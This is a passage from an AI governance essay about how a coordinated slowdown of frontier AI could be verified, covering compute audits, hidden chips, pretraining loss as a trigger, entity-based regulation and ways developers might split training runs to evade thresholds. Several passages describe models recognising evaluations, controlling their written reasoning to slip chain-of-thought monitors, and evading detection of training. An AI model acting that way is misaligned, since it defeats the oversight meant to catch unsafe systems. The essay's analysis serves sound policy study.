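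Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. They reached that figure by argument rather than measurement, since they still only hoped to make the plan workable and no audit was running that could have shown how much disguised research went undetected.

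If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, it would matter more under a tight cap than a loose one. A company reporting 20 per cent could be at 26, nearly a third over its limit, and one reporting 15 could be at 21. Either would still be far below 66, so the audit could confirm a large slowdown but not a full halt, because a company that reported no capabilities work might still be using 6 per cent of its compute for it. For a company with two million H100-equivalents, that would be 120,000 of them.

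An auditor also has to convince people who cannot see the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows the difficulty. METR got unusual access to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out. A rival deciding whether to stop its own training would have to take much of such an audit on trust. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

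### Chips that a state keeps hidden

Governments would face the same two tasks as auditors, with even less reason to trust each other. To check declared chips, researchers have proposed using inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of a sample of jobs to see whether they produce the declared result. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, reviews this work in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. The data centres could restart once better tools were available.

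Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared chips that a state already owns harder to track than new ones. They expect the tracking of new chips to work even under a strict limit, such as a rule that registers groups of 16, because so few factories can make them. They estimate that, without active concealment, detection becomes much harder at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

They derive that number mainly from cooling. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts, which is just enough for big cooling towers, since operators find these economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside such a small building stands out in a satellite picture. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer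 built a classifier to find data centres in satellite pictures, and its results fit this reasoning. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Four missed sites are weak evidence for a lower boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records would be of limited help, because the utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

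A state that tried to hide its chips would hide more of them than these estimates suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI used ownership records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for as an outer bound.

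How much a secret site matters depends on the limit. OpenAI's share of world compute at the end of 2025 amounts to two or three million H100-equivalents, so a secret site of 10,000 would add at most half a per cent to the allocation of a company that size. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training compute would be much more vulnerable, because the same site could reach it within days.

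## The case for measuring the model itself

An inspector who found a secret site and counted its chips would still not know how capable the model trained there was. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how to pace AI development, but both would rather measure the model than count the FLOP used to train it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that pretraining loss now reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does. He also thinks a developer with no limit on its research pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

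FLOP totals can also rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. OpenAI put heavy post-training into a smaller model because expanding post-training takes a lot of testing and good data, and it was short of time as rivals gained on it. A compute threshold set between the two totals would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

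In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that AI laws around the world largely assumed that larger-scale pretraining was the route to more advanced AI. At the time, progress from pretraining seemed to be stalling, and companies were turning to reasoning models. That progress has since sped up again, but if Kaplan is right about algorithms, a law that counts FLOP will miss much of it too.

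Kaplan objects to the FLOP total of a single run, but he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. His criticism therefore doesn't undermine the argument for auditing a company's whole compute allocation. Anthropic also still supports thresholds, and since June 2026 it has asked for the one that applies to large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP.

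### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, which is the same thing as pretraining loss, is calculated from these probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

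Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1:

(−ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) / 3 = (1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.5

A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2, and its log-perplexity would be about 1.2. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token. Dividing the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, gives the number of bits needed to store each token with the model's help, which directly measures the compression that Pachocki describes.

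OpenAI's published figures come from code that the models had not seen in training. The table combines them with the typical probability that each one implies:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
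| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The unreleased model scored only 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, but another improvement of that size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's range.

### Pachocki's argument for a shared limit

Pachocki's main evidence is that new abilities arrived as loss fell. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fluent conversation came first, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), Pachocki says the transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared in models with a loss below about 0.8.

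Faisal also argues that loss remains useful as a measure for longer than benchmarks do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and once the best models solve nearly all of them, it no longer distinguishes those models from each other. He notes that this now happens within months of a benchmark's release. Loss can keep falling as long as some of the text remains hard to predict.

The measure should also work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", as Pachocki puts it. If AI agents discover a better way to train models, the next model may take fewer researchers and fewer FLOP, and an indicator based on either would understate the progress. But a model that predicts text better will still have a lower loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Pachocki's forecast that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms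 as early as 2027.

Timing may be the biggest advantage of using loss to trigger a conditional halt. A developer can forecast the loss of a large run from a series of smaller ones, and can measure it directly before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki regards reinforcement learning as potentially risky, and a limit on loss could stop a model before that stage, whereas tests of the finished model come too late to do so.

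Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, measured by loss and other indicators, and promise not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set another limit and another condition. He also wants shared rules for evaluating such models and for challenging developers' safety arguments about them. He expects the need to grow, because he thinks that current ways of checking whether a model has the goals its developers intended will work less well as loss falls, and that models will get better at noticing when they are being tested.

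The historical link between loss and capability is looser than it first appears from the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. Almost all of that improvement came from post-training. Loss has fallen quickly only since GPT-5.3. METR examined this recent period two days after Pachocki's post and, according to 机器之心, found that loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that a broad index of capability had not sped up as much. The capability gain that accompanies a given fall in loss therefore seems to vary.

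The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that some of the recent drop is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, said of the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The limits he concedes

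Pachocki himself names four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues list before adding their own. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic's scores, which Kaplan published in reply, run from 0.313 for the original Claude in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Anthropic passed Pachocki's danger range before it released its first model.

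The main technical reason is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If another tokenizer cuts the passage into 150 tokens and a second model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 90 but the average is 0.60. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The tokenizer difference would not explain a gap as wide as the one between the two companies, though, and the choice of test text also affects scores.

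Percentages allow a rougher comparison, because a change of tokenizer affects all of a company's scores in about the same proportion. Loss fell by similar percentages at both companies, about 28 per cent from the first Claude to Anthropic's unreleased model and about 26 per cent from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's unreleased model. But this comparison works only if each company kept one tokenizer throughout, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change.

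Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the problem fairly easily by testing everyone's models on one shared dataset. When Davidmanheim raised his objection, several OpenAI employees likewise replied that adjusting the scores was not hard, and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

Pachocki also concedes that loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A developer can't tell from a score of 0.73 whether to strengthen its defences against biological misuse or against theft. Nor does anyone know the lowest loss that any model could reach. It must be above zero, since some text is unpredictable, and close to it even a small drop in loss might represent a large gain in ability. Larsen and colleagues think both problems make it uncertain when to impose a limit, but they aren't much troubled by this because they would impose one now.

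They worry more about Pachocki's remaining concession, that loss doesn't measure anything gained after pretraining. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could help build smarter successors despite a cap on loss. They still conclude that a cap would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing.

### Testing what a finished model can do

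A test of the finished model covers any abilities added in post-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers publish frameworks that state in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. A result above the stated level acts as a trigger because the framework links it to decisions about developing or releasing the model.

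At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made commitments that take effect only when a model reaches a threshold. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, sees a political advantage in such commitments, because people who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it can sign the same agreement. But the commitments depend on accurate tests, and the foundation judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected of them.

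The problem has grown since then, at least for abilities that help with AI research. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* METR's finding that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. Pachocki is referring to this weakness when he says that benchmarks go stale.

Combining many benchmarks can keep them useful for longer. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this to place models on one scale over time. Epoch AI found that the frontier on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains Anthropic's version, which uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks.

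On that internal version, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and its unreleased November model scores 186.3. At 14 points a year, the 6.9-point gap would be about six months of progress. People outside the company could not have measured the gap because they had no access to the stronger model. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

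### Kaplan's combination of measures

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning but objects to using it as the only limit. He argues that models with nearly equal loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning, that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no drawback, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous.

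He supports this with four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the models with stronger pretraining did better:

| Claude model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that a better pretrained model generalises more successfully from alignment training. In contrast, Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach bad behaviour. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents partly to flawed environments.

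Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan himself calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. On the other side, OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he argues that the models used as monitors will improve too, and that restricting only pretraining would be riskier on balance. The two scientists disagree about which stage of training makes a model harder to control, and neither has the data to settle it.

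凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan would add three measures to loss: overall capability after training, the ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An index such as Epoch AI's could supply the overall capability score. Tests of whether a model can get past its monitors would bear directly on Pachocki's milestone, since they compare the model's abilities with the tools meant to monitor it. To judge acceleration, Kaplan would also track how involved humans remain in the research.

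Acceleration is probably the hardest of these to quantify. When METR assessed it at Anthropic in October, much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Lorica nevertheless argues that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

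A rival would have little reason to trust these figures if only the developer could check them. Kaplan therefore relies on the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting. These evaluators could test the strongest unreleased models, which are the most likely to speed up research.

### How the measures fit Amodei's plans

Kaplan's measures are meant to support a wider campaign by Amodei, who called for coordinated slowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei published a sequel on 30 November 2026. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it set out five elements for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken alone. One step was to delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting its models' weights. Anthropic chose to do this without any indicator triggering the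 delay.

Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period, during which a company would not use a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable AI. Evaluators would use that time to apply Kaplan's measures, scoring the model's capabilities, its ability to get past monitors and its likely effect on the pace of research. The cooling-off period is a short deployment lag, and it depends on the same accounting for chips.

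The cooling-off period is weaker than Pachocki's limit in one respect, because it begins only when a model exists. A limit on loss would apply before that, and a compute limit earlier still. During the cooling-off period, thieves could take the weights, or the company could break its promise under pressure from a competitor. But the period covers the use that worries Kaplan and Pachocki most, and it applies whatever mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning produced the model.

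People who favour limits on compute have a different objection to both approaches. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected that limiting the models a company may create would build up the overhang Lifland warns of, and that a competitor could suddenly end the slowdown by stealing the unused algorithms. Larsen and colleagues share the concern and would limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as frontier pretraining runs, but they would support a cap on loss alone if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki's post does not say who the third party would be.

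## The case against fixed numerical triggers

Even an impartial judge of compliance would not satisfy critics who object to fixed numbers as such. Some doubt that any number can track danger. Others want the law to target companies instead of models, or think that limits on individual models do too little while the research behind those models continues.

### Doubts that a number can track danger

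Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than some other number. To justify a threshold, a government would have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws are formulas that link training compute to a model's performance, but Hooker argues that they have held up only for pretraining loss. Some abilities, such as writing code, improve fairly predictably with scale. Others follow irregular curves, and many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models. This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal too, since a developer that can forecast a model's loss still can't forecast what the model will be able to do.

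Hooker also gives cases in which a model's size is a poor guide to its performance. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Her examples mostly compare newer small models with older large ones, so they are better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute doesn't matter.

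A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, shows how a threshold can be too strict for some models and too lax for others. It set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of its general threshold. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the lower threshold sixfold but did not appear any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training material, so that only the general threshold applied.

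*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), a newsletter post on Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball, who later joined the White House technology policy office, gives an economic reason to expect gaming. Companies already try to cut costs, including compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball contrasts this with American bank regulation, where the rules depend on how much capital a bank holds and companies don't generally try to become smaller.

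Ball thinks a government can respond to cheaper training in two ways, both bad. If it raises the threshold as the frontier advances, the law will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold alone, the law will cover more and more of the industry as hardware gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A ban at either threshold would then affect dozens of models, many of them probably well behind the frontier.

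Later versions of California's SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the two thresholds are equivalent. If the price of compute halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the effective threshold would double without new legislation. Such a rule keeps small companies out of a reporting scheme, but in a halt it would loosen the limit just as compute became easier to get.

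In another Hyperdimensional post, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball considers rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. He argues that such a rule would show anyone who wants to avoid it exactly how to do so, by using several data centres and staying under the threshold at each. He admitted that nobody knew whether training could work across different companies' sites or different types of chip. More recent work, such as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), treats the possibility as a serious problem for plans that depend on finding large clusters. Ball also fears, more broadly, that controls would drive AI development out of sight, as in the war on drugs.

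Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies that AI is a distinct thing to control. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, describes it as an outgrowth of ordinary computing, a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. To govern AI, a government would have to control all four, and he warns that such plans could concentrate extraordinary power. In *The Myth of AGI*, he also rejects the reasoning behind fears of human-level AI, so better measurement alone would not change his mind.

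Mueller's argument implies that nobody can count the AI compute a trigger depends on, because nothing separates it from other compute. For large training runs, the evidence is against him. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten model designs, from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody in the data centres studied was trying to disguise the work, and electricity use alone can't distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Mueller's objection therefore matters most when a limit is very low or a developer is determined to cheat.

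Hooker would have regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests of the risks they care about. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach, defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A percentile works for choosing which models to inspect, but it is a poor trigger for a halt. There is always a top 5 per cent, so the rule would stop the leading developers however safe their models were and let everyone else continue.

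### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball later proposed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they would apply the law to a company because of its size or spending, whatever models it makes. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could also count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

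One argument against a fixed compute threshold is that it makes regulators answer questions about training compute that are getting harder. They must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after its release. They must also decide whether the law covers a model trained below the threshold if its developer used a more efficient design discovered by a model above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer these questions differently and companies to arrange their training accordingly.

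Triggers that refer directly to dangerous abilities can also be a problem, because a company that took on new duties whenever it found such an ability would have a reason not to look. A conditional halt would strengthen that reason, since a company that looked could lose the whole training run. Some risks also don't depend on any single model, such as the theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or the combined abilities of many small models working together.

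SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. Under its definitions, reproduced by CounselStack, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model above the compute threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft, on which the software trade group BSA commented, set the limit at $100 million. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, frontier developers must publish transparency reports whatever their revenue, but most other duties apply only to large ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that uses the same revenue test and adds yearly outside audits. According to KPMG, that law and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

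A company has to exceed both limits to count as large, so it can avoid the heavier duties by staying under either one. The law would be harder to game if exceeding either limit triggered those duties.

A company might try to stay under a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing itself. If it spends $2.4 billion a year on research, it could move the work into three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. SB 53 prevents this tactic for revenue by adding up the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or share a controller, even through intermediaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no such clause, but they point out that the law already has ways to look past corporate structure. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for a company's obligations, and banking regulators test for common control. With so few companies at the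 frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious.

A genuine spin-off would be harder to challenge, since the new companies might have no common controller. But they would have to share chips and research results by contract, or do without, so they would probably lose some capability. A spin-off could also delay a laboratory's classification as a large developer under SB 53. A laboratory that became independent in January 2027 would have no revenue of its own for 2026, so it might not count as large until 2028, whatever it trained in the meantime.

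Hiring a contractor is an easier way around the revenue test. A large company could pay an independent startup to train a model without necessarily controlling the startup. The fee would count towards the startup's revenue, which limits the size of the job. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* (2025), a newsletter post written before the bill became law, warns that such thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource regulated work to small, exempt firms. It adds that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP isn't safer just because a startup trained it.

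The author also thinks that a large company could license somebody else's base model and customise it without taking on a large developer's duties. A reader disagreed in the comments, pointing out that the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. The law's wording allows either interpretation.

Ball's remark that companies don't try to shrink supports a revenue test better than the spending test he later proposed, because research spending, like compute, is a cost. A company could also record research as product development, the same relabelling that compute auditors have to catch. The remark isn't always true of company size either. Out of Control cites France, where a threshold at 50 employees distorts the growth of firms. Still, the leading laboratories are far above the proposed threshold of $1 billion a year. Judging by its compute spending in the first half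 of 2026, Anthropic would have to cut its research budget by about nine-tenths to get below it.

Companies below the threshold are a greater concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers and that they have no very good answer to this.

For a halt, the bigger limitation of a size test is that it determines which companies must obey but not when they must stop, because a company doesn't suddenly grow when it trains something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law would require of large developers, from disclosure to the kind of constant supervision that nuclear plants receive. If the law included a conditional halt, somebody would still have to choose an indicator. That could be an industry body with legally binding rules for all frontier developers, which Lawfare reports the US executive branch is considering.

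Officials could also decide case by case. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer can't stay just below a threshold that nobody has published, but a rival government couldn't check that officials were applying the threshold, which makes this approach a poor basis for a mutual halt.

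### Limiting research, or stopping all training

Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, called it crucial to limit AI research itself, not just training runs or model capabilities. Stein-Perlman's preferred method is a cap on research compute, followed by deployment lags.

Both methods still need an indicator. A cap depends on the share or amount of compute that goes to research, so somebody has to decide which jobs count as research. A lag that limited researchers to models more than six months old would require somebody to decide when each model came into existence. Developers often make new systems by fine-tuning existing models, combining them or giving them new tools, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could define in general which changes produce a new model. A company could present its strongest system as a small update to one that was already old enough.

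David Manheim, the post's author and a co-author of the taxonomy of Goodhart failures, agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Because the risk is high and uncertain, he would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. He somewhat favors pretraining loss as a measure for those rules because he thinks it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

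During a full stop, no training is allowed, so a developer can't gain anything by staying just under a limit. An inspector who found a training run would not need to work out its size, but would still have to recognise it as training, which is easy only if the data centres are shut.

If data centers stayed open to serve customers, a developer could try to hide reinforcement learning among the ordinary traffic, because much of that work consists of running the model to produce attempts. The learning step used only a tiny fraction of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The proportion would be different for a language model, but an inspector who looked only for that step could miss most of the work. If a model learned continuously while serving customers, there would be no clear line between use and training.

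It would also be hard to know when to lift a halt. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubts that anyone will find a way soon. The stop Manheim proposes would end when the parties agreed on rules. Agreement is easier to observe than safety, but this condition would give those most eager to resume a reason to settle for weak rules.

A literal halt to all training would also stop a hospital from training a program that reads X-rays. Mueller's objection is strongest here, since small training jobs run on ordinary computers everywhere. An enforceable version would need a minimum size, such as the 10^22 FLOP below which Scher and colleagues would require neither approval nor monitoring. Manheim's comment doesn't include one. Any minimum would give developers a reason to split their training into pieces that fall below it.

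## Whether a training run can be split into parts too small to count

A developer could divide a run in three ways, each relying on a different gap in enforcement. It can call successive stages of a run separate runs, if the counting rule allows it. It can rent chips from several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole run. Researchers call this compute structuring, after "structuring", the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. It can also train one model on its own chips at many distant sites, each too small for regulators to register.

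### Stages that look like separate runs

The European Commission counts a developer's successive training stages together, which is harder when a different developer runs each stage. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that ran for 70 days in the summer of 2026. Competitors took the current best model, trained it further by any method they liked, and replaced it if their version predicted text measurably better. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored higher on average across 11 benchmarks than a model eight times its size.

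The organisers did not prescribe hardware or training time, so a regulator who wanted the total compute would have needed figures from every winner. The European one-third test would not help much. If ten independent companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute already spent on a model, they would multiply the total by nearly 14, and none of them would take on a developer's duties unless the Commission intervened.

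### Runs divided among cloud providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud companies could catch most attempts to split up a training run with data they mostly collect already. A provider would flag a job as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeded a set level. Regulators would then add up the compute of each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.

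For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, one proposal is to flag jobs from 10^24 FLOP, so a developer would have to split a run into more than 100 parts to stay below that level. The proposal also includes a threshold for computing speed, set low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, that speed is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s running at full speed. Customers can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but they still have to do the computation that training needs.

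The method adds up jobs by customer. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they check customers' identities and share reports. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. An unrecognised front company would also make a customer's total too low. Seferis and Fist identify one technical failure, which occurs when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data.

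Providers also have to recognise training when customers disguise it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats this as necessary for catching split runs, because adding up jobs doesn't help if customers can pass them off as other work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in simulated records of a data centre's electricity use. Only one of eight disguises beat their detector over short periods, and over a full day the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the runs using that disguise. In small-scale training, the same disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent.

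These tools work only at sites that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but excludes the search for undeclared chips from its scope. A developer using its own unregistered chips would therefore escape all of these tools.

### How distant sites train one model

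In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips works on a different batch of text, and the groups combine their results after every batch, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods combine results much less often. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own text for perhaps 30 steps, then calculates how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again from the same point. If θ is the shared model and θ_r is the version that site r ends up with, the next shared model for R sites is:

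θ − (1/R) × Σ (θ − θ_r)

Suppose one parameter starts at 2.0 and three sites move it to 2.1, 2.2 and 2.6. The average change is 0.3, so all three sites resume from 2.3.

The sites can also compress the changes before sending them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only one value in 64, rounded to 2 bits, and saved what it left out for later rounds. This cut the size of each exchange more than 146-fold. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time.

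The copies drift apart between merges, which wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and it roughly extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model. Developers can avoid this by giving each site only some of the model's layers, but the sites must then exchange data at every step.

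Large companies already train models across several sites to get around electricity shortages. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 per cent of the speed of training in a single one. A regulator would have more trouble with training spread across small sites on ordinary internet connections.

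### Rahman's test of the 16-chip rule

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modelled that case in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026. He assumes that a well-funded developer wants to secretly train a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip threshold for registering clusters is in force, so the developer keeps every site within it. The sites have home-grade connections of 100 megabits per second, and regulators search for them using satellites, electricity and water records, traffic monitoring and inspections.

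Sixteen H100s can perform 1.584 × 10^16 operations a second, so at full use a site would produce:

1.584 × 10^16 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Doing this in two years would take about 38 such sites running at full speed, or about 95 at a more realistic 40 per cent.

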